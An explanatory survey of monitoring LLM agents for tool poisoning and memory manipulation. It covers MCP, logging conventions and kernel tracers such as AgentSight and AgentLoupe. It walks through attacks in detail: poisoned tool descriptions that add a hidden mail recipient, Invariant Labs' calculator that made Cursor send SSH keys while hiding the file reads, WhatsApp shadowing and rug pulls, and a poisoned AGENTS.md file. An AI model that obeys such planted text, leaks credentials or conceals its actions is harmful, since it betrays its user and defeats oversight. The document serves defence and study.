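# Runtime monitoring of LLM agents for tool poisoning and memory manipulation

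## What does an LLM agent read, remember and do, and what can be watched?

Runtime monitoring of LLM agents is the practice of recording and checking what an agent reads, decides and does while it works. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, calls tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail search, a calendar lookup, a database query or a command line. Most of the security problem arises because the model only reads and writes text. Someone who can change the text an agent reads, whether in a tool's description, a tool's result or a note saved last month, can change what the agent does next, and may not need a stolen password or a malicious program.

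### One run of an office assistant

For example, an assistant might have access to one person's mail and calendar. The user, Dana, types, "Find Priya's message about the budget review and reply with a time on Thursday when I'm free."

The program around the model first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an office assistant would work in much the same way. The prompt is a list containing general instructions, definitions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and, last, the user's message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

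Each tool definition has a name, an input schema (a formal list of the arguments it accepts) and a tool description, which explains in natural language what the tool does and when to use it. The model reads all of this as ordinary prompt text. In the template in Anthropic's *Define tools*, the tool definitions come before the developer's system prompt. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences per tool and says detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well a model uses tools. A defender therefore can't just tell the model to ignore descriptions, because it would then have little basis for choosing between tools.

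The model reads the prompt and writes a request to call `search_mail` with two arguments, Priya's name and the words "budget review". As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, the model only writes this structured request; the surrounding program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back. (Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's servers instead, and the developer usually receives a record of the call after it has run.) The next prompt contains everything from the previous one, plus the call and its result.

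Priya's message comes back. The model calls `list_events` for Thursday, gets a list with a gap at 3 pm, and calls `send_mail` with an address and a two-line reply. Priya had mentioned that mornings are difficult for her, so the model also requests that the program save the note "Priya prefers afternoon meetings." Then it writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop. The task took five passes through the model and four tool calls, and Dana may have seen only the closing message.

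The saved note matters because very little else survives the end of a session. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with a fresh context window (the limited span of text a model can take in at once). According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, instruction files written by the user and notes written by the model carry knowledge across sessions. An agent's persistent memory is the set of records it saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. Anthropic's memory tool for developers uses the ordinary loop. The model checks a memory directory before it starts a task, writes files there as it works and reads them back in later conversations, while the developer's program carries out each file operation.

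Two weeks later Dana asks for another meeting with Priya. The assistant retrieves the note and proposes 4 pm. The new session doesn't include Priya's original mail, so nobody can tell from the new prompt whether the note is accurate or whose words led to it.

The record can lose detail even within a single session. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Bolin notes that part of this version is an opaque encrypted item. Anyone who wants the full text of a long run has to record it as it happens.

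### Host, client and server

Dana's assistant discovers and calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for this, which Anthropic released in November 2024. The application Dana uses is the *host*. It holds the conversation, connects to the model and enforces permissions. The host contains *clients* that it creates, and each client communicates with exactly one *server*. The servers offer the tools and may run on Dana's machine or remotely over the internet.

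In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the host keeps the full conversation, and servers should not be able to read it or see into one another. The calendar server receives a request for Thursday's events but not the reason for it. This protects Dana's privacy, but it also means the calendar server's operator can't judge whether the request made sense. Only the host has both the request and the reason. However, the host puts the mail and calendar servers' descriptions in the same prompt, and the model reads both.

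Two messages do most of the work. With `tools/list`, a client asks a server what it offers, and the reply is a list of definitions. An entry for the mail tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Sends an email from the user's account. Use it only when the user has asked for a message to go out.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   {"type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address"},
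      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the message"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for this part of the standard, allows a definition to also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and optional annotations that describe the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The client sends the second message, `tools/call`, with a tool's name and arguments. The server returns content (text, images, audio or links to files) and a flag that marks errors.

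A server's owner can freely write much of what an agent reads. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) single out three fields that agent frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, pass to the model word for word. The model uses the tool description while it plans, the descriptions inside the input schema while it fills in arguments, and the tool's result while it decides what to do next.

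The list of tools can also change while the agent is in use. Under the specification, a server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when this happens, but it is not required to.

The July 2026 version of the standard removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now sent independently, and it requires HTTP requests to carry the method and tool name in their headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A network gateway can now detect that the assistant called `send_mail` without parsing the request body. But it no longer receives a session identifier linking that call to the calendar lookup a few seconds earlier, so the host has to provide the link.

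### Why instructions and data arrive together

Dana's request, the tool descriptions, Priya's mail and the saved note should carry different amounts of authority. The model can take orders from Dana but should use Priya's mail only as a source of facts. It receives them all as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. Labels mark where each role begins and ends, and the model is meant to treat text under a tool label as information, never as instructions.

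In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how well models keep track of those labels. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. In a short conversation about gardening, run on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the labels were in place and 83% after the researchers removed them all. The wording alone therefore produced nearly the same result. A single conversation is weak evidence, but they report that style outweighs labels in several other models too.

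Databases had a similar problem, which parameterised queries largely solved. The engine receives the command and the user's data separately and never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates data from instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

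David C advises limiting what the system can do, enforcing those limits with ordinary code, and logging enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to succeed, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

Four terms cover the failures that such monitoring is meant to catch:

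- **Tool poisoning** is the placing of instructions for the model in a tool's description, parameter schema or other metadata.
- **Memory poisoning** is causing an agent to store a false or hostile record that will influence later actions.
- **Memory drift** is the gradual departure of stored memory from the facts or the user's instructions, with or without an attacker.
- **Model manipulation** is altering or replacing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or planting a hidden trigger in them, so that its behaviour changes.

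Drift could affect Dana's assistant even if nobody means harm. If Priya changes her working hours and nobody updates the note, the assistant will keep offering her afternoons.

### Four places to watch

A recorder can attach to Dana's run at four points.

| Observation point | What a monitor records there | What it would hold for Dana's run |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Processes, files and system calls on a machine | The assistant's process, and a small file that appears in the memory directory |
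| Network | Connections and, where the monitor can read it, the traffic they carry | Connections to the model provider and to any remote mail or calendar server, perhaps with tool names from the headers |
| Semantic layer | The text the model reads and writes: prompts, tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved memories and replies | The wording of the tool descriptions, Priya's mail, the calendar entries, the reply and the note |
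| Agent layer | The sequence of decisions: tools chosen, arguments passed, memories read or written, tasks delegated | A mail search, a calendar lookup, a message to Priya's address and a saved note, in that order |

The semantic and agent layers overlap. The body of the reply to Priya, for example, is both text that the model wrote and an argument in a tool call. The layers differ mostly in what an analyst checks. At the semantic layer, the analyst checks whether a calendar entry contains an instruction that doesn't belong there, and at the agent layer, whether a message to this particular address follows from anything Dana requested. A trace, which is a time-ordered record of one run across both layers, lets the analyst check both together.

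Memory may show up in either layer, depending on how the developer built the agent. According to Anthropic, searches of past chats in the Claude apps appear as tool calls, so a recorder at the agent layer would log each one. If a program instead pastes saved notes into the opening prompt, there is no call to record, and only the text of the prompt shows that the agent used a memory.

The host is the natural place for both kinds of recorder because everything passes through it. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool usage but leaves the details to client developers. The US National Security Agency criticises this gap in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

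### Before, during and after a run

Runtime monitoring covers the time the assistant is in use, from the loading of its tools to its last action. Scanning before deployment means that a person or program examines a server's tool descriptions, or a model's weights, before anyone connects them to real mail. The scan doesn't have to be fast, but it covers only what existed that day, and a server can change its tool list a week later. Investigation afterwards tries to explain a problem, such as a message sent to the wrong address, and its success depends heavily on what a monitor recorded during the run.

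Monitors also differ in how much they intervene. *Observing* means only recording events. *Alerting* means notifying a person or another system that something looks wrong while the run continues. *Blocking* means stopping an action before it takes effect. The model can only request an action, so the host can check the request before sending any `tools/call`. The host can also hold back a new tool description or a tool's result before it enters the prompt, or a note before it reaches the memory store. An alert raised after `send_mail` has succeeded can help with the clean-up but can't recall the message.

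The MCP specification addresses the first of these gaps by recommending that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. Hosts may not follow these recommendations, so a defender has to check what a given host does.

### How to count attacks and detections

Attack success rate is the share of attack trials that a study counts as successful. Studies differ in what they count as success and in which trials they include. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tool poisoning, excludes trials with invalid outputs. If an agent produces invalid output in 20 of 100 trials and carries out the attack in 40, its attack success rate is 50% by this method, but 40% if all trials are included.

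The studies also define "success" differently. Wang and colleagues count a trial as successful once the model calls a legitimate tool to perform the malicious action. Shaikh and Montaruli actually ran the tools, and they distinguish between issuing a tool call, contacting the attacker's endpoint, and confirmed arrival of secret data.

Recall, precision and false-positive rate describe a detector's performance, and all three can be calculated by hand from Shaikh and Montaruli's results. They tested a scanner that searches for suspicious text patterns, using 45 attack scenarios and 125 harmless tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the attacks and 9 of the harmless descriptions, a false-positive rate of 7.2%.

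- **Recall**, the share of attacks flagged, is 20 out of 45, or 44%.
- **False-positive rate**, the share of harmless items flagged, is 9 out of 125, or 7.2%.
- **Precision**, the share of flags that are attacks, is 20 out of 29, or 69%.

Only 26 of the 45 scenarios target the description field, which probably accounts for part of the low recall. The precision figure depends on how common attacks are in the test set, where more than a quarter of the items were hostile. With a thousand harmless descriptions for every poisoned one, the same scanner would still catch 44% of the poisoned descriptions, but it would raise about 72 false alarms for each poisoned description, and its precision would fall below 1%.

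None of these detector measures can replace the attack success rate. An attack that the monitor flags may still succeed if the monitor only raises alerts. If the monitor misses a poisoned description but the model ignores it, the miss lowers the monitor's recall even though the attack failed.

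## What do endpoint and network monitors miss, and how can it be recorded?

Endpoint and network monitors record what a machine does, but a poisoned tool description acts by changing the text a model reads. These monitors can still detect some of these attacks because they end in an unusual action. Others end with a trusted program doing something the user permitted, and explaining them requires a record of the text the model read.

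### A hidden recipient

Suppose Dana connects the office assistant to a third MCP server, a free time zone converter, and that `send_mail` accepts an optional argument for blind copies. The converter's owner later edits its tool description, adding an instruction among the sentences about time zones. The instruction is to blind-copy any mail about meetings to an address the owner controls, and it includes a plausible administrative reason.

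Dana asks for a reply to Priya about the budget review. The model reads all the tool descriptions and writes a `send_mail` request with Priya's address, the extra address and a correct two-line reply. It never calls the converter.

The attacker hasn't broken into anything. The mail program is genuine, Dana's account has permission to send mail, and Dana asked for this message. The NSA describes a demonstrated attack with a similar structure, in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led a client to expose a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

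| Record | What it holds for this run | Does it show the extra recipient? | Does it show the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint sensor | The assistant's usual process, files and connections | No | No |
| Network sensor | Encrypted connections to the usual servers | Only if it decrypts traffic and reads the request body | Only if it also keeps the decrypted reply that listed the tools |
| Identity log | A valid token for Dana's account and an operation that the token allows | No | No |
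| Tool-call log | A call to `send_mail`, with its arguments if the log keeps them | Yes, if it keeps arguments | No |
| Full trace | Dana's request, every tool description in the prompt, the calls and their results | Yes | Yes |

The mail provider's delivery log would list the extra address too, but an analyst with only that log or the tool-call log can't tell why the address is there. It may have come from a tool description, a request from Dana, an instruction in Priya's mail, an old note the assistant retrieved, or a mistake by the model. Each cause calls for a different response, and disconnecting the time zone server would help only if its tool description was the cause.

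The "yes" in the bottom right corner is an inference. The trace holds a description containing an address, followed by a call containing the same address. If that address appears nowhere else in the prompt, the description is almost certainly the cause. Strictly proving this would require rerunning the task without the edited sentence and checking whether the extra recipient disappears.

### What ordinary sensors do catch

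The example is close to the worst case for conventional monitoring because the attack uses a permitted tool and a familiar connection. Many attacks leave much clearer traces. In *AgentSight*, a paper on a monitoring system for agents on Linux, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which hidden text on a web page made a coding agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. An endpoint sensor can record that file read, and a network sensor can record the new destination, without detecting that a language model was involved.

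*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detection system that Uber runs for its employees' agents, gives a similar example. A user asks for a summary of a support ticket, and the agent reads the machine's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) and makes a web request. Summarising a ticket shouldn't involve those keys, and many existing security rules cover access to them.

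Ordinary controls can also prevent damage without inspecting prompts. The NSA advises routing outgoing connections through a filtering proxy or a data loss prevention system (software that checks outgoing data for sensitive content), and allowing only specified addresses and methods. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox with narrow permissions and regularly scanning the local network for unauthorised MCP servers. In Dana's case, a mail rule that holds messages blind-copied to unknown outside addresses would stop the attack, whatever caused the blind copy. A proxy on her machine wouldn't help, because the remote mail server delivers the copy.

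Coding agents are hard to monitor from the endpoint or network because they read unfamiliar files and contact new servers during legitimate work. Zheng and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the distance between an agent's intent, which is in the text that passes to and from the model, and its low-level actions on the machine. In their example, an agent asked to tidy up some code reads a hostile web page while searching for documentation and inserts a backdoor. The application's log shows a successful call to run a script, and the system's log shows a shell process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but they would look the same if the agent had done its job properly.

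A log of prompts and tool calls may contain the hostile instruction but omit what a script did after it started. The script's effects appear in a log of system calls, which doesn't include the instruction. Defenders can collect the missing text in several ways, which differ in what they cover and whom the defender has to trust.

### Recording inside the agent framework

The most direct method is to add recording code to the agent framework at the points where it builds a prompt, calls the model and runs a tool. At those points the text is unencrypted and the program can still link each step to the one that led to it.

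OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, and it has been writing conventions for generative AI. The basic unit is a *span*, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each attribute a requirement level, and these levels largely decide whether a later investigation can succeed:

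| Operation | Required or recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider, model name, token counts | System instructions, messages in, messages out, list of tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name, and where available the call identifier and the tool's description | Arguments, result |

By default, the framework doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs. The convention recommends against recording the list of tool definitions by default because it can be large.

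These defaults would miss the evidence of the hidden recipient. The span for `send_mail` would include that tool's description, which is clean. The poisoned description belongs to the converter, which the model never called, so no span contains it. The arguments are opt-in as well, so the extra address is missing. A company that follows the convention's defaults could record only the name of the mail tool, the time of the call and a token count.

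The defaults are sensible because prompts contain private mail and business data and take up a lot of storage, and the staff who need performance figures usually shouldn't be able to read the prompts. For production systems where data volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. The upload code should run for every operation, even if the monitoring system keeps only a sample of traces. This matters for security because the one poisoned run may not be in the sample.

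Storage size also seems a weaker objection to recording tool definitions than to recording conversations. A server's list of tools probably stays the same across thousands of runs, so a recorder could store each distinct version once and log only a short hash (a fingerprint computed from the text) with each run.

The conventions are still changing. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release, and capturing content was still opt-in. A detection rule that depends on a particular field name could therefore stop working after an update. Developers must also find suitable places to attach the recording code in each framework, test it, and maintain it as the framework changes (OpenTelemetry,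 2026).

Joining the client's record to the server's is also a problem, now that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no protocol-level sessions. A finalised MCP proposal documents how to carry trace context, a standard set of identifiers for a run and its steps, in a metadata field of each message. If the host and the mail server both adopt this convention, the spans they record can refer to the same run.

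Even complete framework records need interpretation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes this weakness in LangChain, a widely used agent framework. LangChain's telemetry would log a call that deletes a table of audit logs, along with the table's name, but not whether the deletion suits the task. It also includes snapshots of an agent's memory, but not which agent changed it or whether the change was legitimate learning or poisoning. In a system with several agents, an investigator could therefore find a false record without being able to tell from the telemetry which agent wrote it.

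Framework instrumentation can also miss whole actions, because it records only the events that the framework exposes. If a tool call starts a shell command that starts other programs, the later steps are not recorded. The defender also has to trust the developer who wrote the recording code and the agent process it runs in, since a compromised process could write a misleading record.

### Recording at a gateway

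A gateway is a server between the agent and the services it uses. One type handles traffic to the tools, another handles traffic to the model, and some products do both. A gateway can record each message and, unlike a recorder that only makes copies, can also block it.

A gateway on the tool side could record most of what happened with Dana's mail, but not her request. The converter's edited description passes through it in the reply to `tools/list`, and the extra address passes through it in the `send_mail` call. The gateway's operator could find the matching address in both messages but couldn't confirm that Dana never asked for a copy. A gateway on the model side could also record the request, because it handles the whole prompt.

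Li and colleagues considered gateways for Uber and chose a different method to collect evidence. They accept that a gateway is easier to build but object that it requires changes to the host applications, doesn't work with streamed responses, and omits information about the environment the agent ran in. They suggest that hosts would need to attach the original prompt and the agent's reasoning to every tool call, perhaps in a new MCP field. That would supply the missing request but reduce privacy, because every tool server that received the field would learn things that MCP's design currently keeps from it. A gateway could remove the field before forwarding the call.

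Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, also acknowledges that a gateway covers only the traffic that people route through it. Planning inside the application, retrieval from a local store and tools that run locally all need their own instrumentation. A server on Dana's laptop, for example, may never exchange a message with the gateway.

The NSA advises organisations to log and inspect each tool's output before passing it to the next tool, but describes current security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing. It says they may provide partial protection and advises using them with care, especially around sensitive data. That warning makes sense because a proxy has to handle messages in readable form, so anyone who runs it or breaks into it can read the mail of everyone whose agent uses it. The defender also has to trust the host to send everything through the proxy.

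### Reading the agent's own session files

Uber's sensor uses the detailed histories that coding agents already keep on the machines where they run. Li and colleagues built it as a small endpoint program that reads the local databases and log files of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. It joins the scattered entries into sessions containing the user's prompts, the agent's recorded reasoning, the MCP calls with their arguments and results, and details of the environment, such as the installed servers and software packages.

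The program runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average. When the paper appeared, Uber had been running the wider system for more than ten months. It had reached over 7,200 machines and was processing more than 10,000 sessions a day. This is good evidence that a large company can routinely collect prompts and tool calls without changing the agents.

The sensor runs hourly, so it can't stop anything, and Uber uses separate hooks inside the agents to block serious credential leaks as they happen. The method also relies on the agents' histories being complete and accurate. The sensor can't read what an application doesn't save, and an update to the application could change the file format.

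In the hidden recipient case, the record may lack the tool descriptions. The paper lists the configuration of each MCP server among the collected data, but it doesn't mention the descriptions as the model read them. An investigator would know that Dana had connected the converter and could retrieve its description from the server, but the owner could have changed it back by then.

### Recording from the kernel: AgentSight

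Programs have to go through the kernel, the central part of an operating system, to open files, start other programs or use the network. Kernel-level observation can therefore record these actions without cooperation from the agent or its framework.

AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the running kernel. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. AgentSight works in five steps.

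1. **Copy the model traffic.** An agent encrypts its messages to the model provider before they leave the machine, usually by calling functions in a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's read and write functions. It copies outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption, so it needs neither a proxy nor a way to break the encryption. It then reassembles responses that arrive in small streamed pieces.
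2. **Record system actions.** Other probes record when a process starts a program, opens a file or connects to a network address.
3. **Discard unrelated activity.** A busy machine produces a huge number of such events. AgentSight tracks which process started which, building a family tree from the agent downwards, and a filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent and its descendants.
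4. **Match text to actions.** AgentSight combines three signals: whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and whether the two share details such as a filename, web address or command.
5. **Ask a second model.** AgentSight turns the combined record into a structured log and gives it to another language model, which acts as a security analyst. Its written assessment and a confidence score are the final output.

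If a model's response contains a command naming a certain file, and a child of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three signals agree. Zheng and colleagues say the signals definitively establish cause and effect. This seems too strong to me​—a claim

 of that kind needs more than closeness in time and matching text, which can coincide by chance when several agents work on the same files.

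In the first of the paper's three case studies, a coding agent had to download and build a software project. The project's introductory file pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction that led to the theft of the account list described above. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

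The other two cases concern reliability. In one, AgentSight's analysis identified a loop in which a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. In the other, which involved a team of six coding agents, a record of 3,153 merged events showed agents waiting for each other because they were competing for locked files.

These cases show that the method can produce a readable account of an incident, but not how reliably it detects attacks. They include only one attack and no set of harmless runs for comparison, so neither recall nor a false-positive rate is available. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so it could itself be a target.

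Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by timing Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight slowed the agent by 3.4% when studying a code repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. These timings don't measure the resources used by the second model, which works separately from the agent.

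On Dana's machine, AgentSight's copy of the model traffic would contain both the converter's description and the extra address. The system-call records would add little, because the remote mail server sends the email. Matching the two is much more useful for agents that run commands locally. If the whole assistant ran on a vendor's servers, a kernel monitor on Dana's laptop would record neither the model traffic nor the assistant's system calls.

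With this method, the defender doesn't have to trust the agent's developer, but does have to trust the kernel, the administrator who loads the probes and everyone with access to the decrypted text. The probes also have to be attached to the encryption code that the agent actually uses.

### Labels that outlast the process: AgentLoupe

AgentSight matches an action to a model's response by relying on the action coming soon afterward and from within the agent's process tree. But an agent can write a file that an unrelated program uses hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop in early October, addresses this by attaching a label to the things an agent touches.

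AgentLoupe copies model traffic much as AgentSight does. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, it assigns the prompt a number and attaches that number as a label to the part of the process that sent the prompt. The label then spreads by fixed rules. A new process inherits its parent's label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network sockets carry labels in a similar way. AgentLoupe keeps the labels in tables managed by eBPF, so the kernel needs no modification.

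In this design, each recorded action includes the number of the model interaction it came from, so an analyst doesn't have to infer the connection from timing. Bao and colleagues call these numbers *semantic causal labels*. The label is only an identifier, and its meaning comes from the saved prompt and response it points to.

Labels that spread too freely would soon cover the whole machine, a problem known as *dependency explosion*. If an agent edits a shared settings file, every program that reads it could inherit the label. AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and records a link to the old one instead of merging the two. It also rejects transfers that would replace a newer label with an older one or carry a label directly into another session, but still records them. Users can exclude noisy files and set labels to expire.

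Bao and colleagues tested two attacks:

- **A delayed action.** A compromised agent saved a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a remote-control connection. AgentLoupe's 165 log entries linked that connection to the model interaction that had produced the script.
- **A poisoned instruction file.** In one session an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that coding agents read. A later session read the file and ran an unauthorised command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe's 126 entries linked the two sessions through the file.

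In both cases, a language model reviewing the trace assigned a threat level of 5, the highest the paper reports, with confidence of 0.95 and 0.90. The second case matters more for persistent memory because the harmful text and the harmful action are in different sessions. A monitor that examines one session at a time can flag the command but can't identify who planted the instruction.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both connections, and their argument is convincing given AgentSight's design. But they haven't tested it, and list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated actions or fail to reach related ones, so the accuracy of the links is unknown beyond two examples.

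Bao and colleagues compared running times with Claude Code, averaging five runs. The table shows their figures beside those from the AgentSight paper, which used different projects and a different machine. Bao and colleagues' averages in the table are simple means of the three tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
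|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from spreading the labels. This added about 1.8 seconds to a 23-second compilation, which makes many system calls. The negative figure can't be a real speed-up, so it shows roughly how noisy these measurements are. A slowdown of under 10% is probably acceptable on machines where agents handle valuable code or credentials.

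A label may not last as long as the memory it marks. eBPF keeps its tables in the computer's working memory, so a restart would presumably erase the labels on files unless another program restored them. A label also isn't carried over when a note is saved to a remote database. If Dana's assistant retrieved a poisoned note two weeks later from a service on another machine, a kernel monitor would also need the memory store's own records.

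### What the audit log should contain

The NSA's May 2026 guidance lists "poor or missing audit logs" among MCP's security problems. The agency says that because the standard leaves the details to developers, many implementations record nothing or only minimal operational details, which makes it much harder to investigate an incident or establish who was responsible.

The NSA recommends logging every tool call and model call, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of the results. The logs should let an investigator follow a sequence of actions across sessions. They should also include source information from each request's HTTP headers, where available, and help detect repeated or malformed requests, failed authorisation and attempts to exceed a role's permissions. The agency also recommends sending the logs to the organisation's existing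 security monitoring system, so that analysts can examine them alongside endpoint and network alerts.

In the case of the hidden recipient, a log of exact parameters would show the extra address. It would also show the cause, which is the converter's description, if the developer takes a model call's parameters to include the full prompt and not just settings such as the model's name. Logging a hash wouldn't replace the missing text, because a hash can confirm that a saved text is unchanged but can't reproduce one that nobody saved.

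The NSA's logging advice doesn't name tool definitions, although the agency warns elsewhere in the same document that a server can often change its capabilities after approval without asking the user again. A defender should therefore add the definitions explicitly. An entry for Dana's mail might look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "4812",
  "step": 3,
  "account": "dana",
  "user_request": "stored-text/91c2",
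  "tool_definitions": {
    "mail": "a41f",
    "calendar": "77b0",
    "timezone": "e3d9"
  },
  "call": "send_mail",
  "arguments": "stored-text/5f08"
}
```

The short codes stand for hashes and references to text stored under tighter access controls. If yesterday's entries had `0c12` for the time zone server, an analyst would know that its definition had changed and could compare the two saved versions.

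In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say more about what to record from the other text an agent reads. Their position paper divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the final reply, and matches each type of attack to the evidence it might leave. They propose logging the identifier, source, age and a hash of each document passage the agent retrieves, so that an investigator can spot a sudden change. For tool results, they propose checking whether the fields, data types and lengths match what the tool should return, and whether text that should be data reads like an instruction. They would also log where a result appears in the prompt, because models may give more weight to text near the end.

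## How does tool poisoning work, and how often does it succeed?

The hidden recipient in Dana's mail is an invented case, but researchers have made real agents do much the same thing. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" and described two working attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Later studies found that such attacks succeed anywhere from almost never to about half the time or more, depending mostly on the model.

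### The calculator

Invariant's first attack used a tool that adds two numbers. The user asked for a sum and approved Cursor's request to run the tool. Cursor then returned the correct answer with a friendly explanation of how addition works.

The model had read a much longer tool description than the user had seen. After a line about adding numbers, it contained instructions to open two files before using the tool. One held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers, and the other held the user's private SSH key. The model had to copy the contents of both into a third argument, a free-text field, supposedly because the tool wouldn't work otherwise. It also had to fill its answer with arithmetic and not mention the files.

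A tool call sends its arguments to the server that owns the tool. When the model called the calculator with two numbers and a long "note" containing the credentials, Cursor itself sent the credentials to the attacker, so no separate upload was needed. Cursor's confirmation dialog didn't help much, because even its expanded view didn't show the full argument.

An endpoint sensor could have detected the agent opening the SSH key. A tool-call log that records arguments would also show the theft, but it would then contain a copy of the key.

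### Forms of the attack

An attacker can put the instructions in several places, and each one requires a different record.

| Form | What the attacker does | What a trace has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Adds instructions to the text that explains a tool | The full description as the model read it |
| Poisoned schema field | Adds them to the explanation of an argument | The whole definition, including the input schema |
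| Hostile tool result | Plants them in data that a tool returns, such as a message or a web page | The result and where it came from |
| Shadowing | Uses one tool's description to change how the model uses another tool | The definitions of all connected tools, including those the agent never called |
| Rug pull | Replaces a harmless definition after the user has approved it | Every version of the definition, with its date |

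A hostile tool result carries its instructions in the tool's output rather than its metadata, so it isn't tool poisoning in the strict sense. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between direct and indirect injection in *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit that reproduces attacks on MCP. Indirect injection requires much less access. Anyone who can email Dana can put text in a tool result, whereas poisoning a description requires control of a server she has connected.

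Shadowing and rug pulls can be combined with the other forms, because shadowing is defined by which tool the instructions affect and a rug pull by when they arrive. Invariant's second attack on Cursor was a simple case of shadowing. A bogus calculator's description included a rule for a trusted email tool, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call.

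A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull. The victim's agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to another server that offered a random fact of the day. The attack had four steps:

1. When the trivia server first started, it supplied a harmless one-line description, and the user approved the tool.
2. The second time it started, it supplied a different description under the same name. Some clients show users a description at installation, but they didn't notify users of later changes.
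3. The new description contained rules for the WhatsApp tool. Messages were to go to the attacker's number, with the user's chat history included.
4. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the chat history.

The agent never called the trivia tool. The data left through WhatsApp's own service, which the user had connected on purpose, so a record of network destinations would look normal. The user had to confirm the message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number but only the beginning of the text, and the chat history was out of view to the right.

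Invariant Labs adds that a server could send the hostile description only briefly, or only to chosen users, so an investigator who downloads the description later may get the harmless version. Sandboxing the server wouldn't prevent the attack, because the server only has to send text.

In a follow-up experiment, Invariant removed the malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it while listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers had to adapt the wording to work inside a tool result and found the attack slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the prompt.

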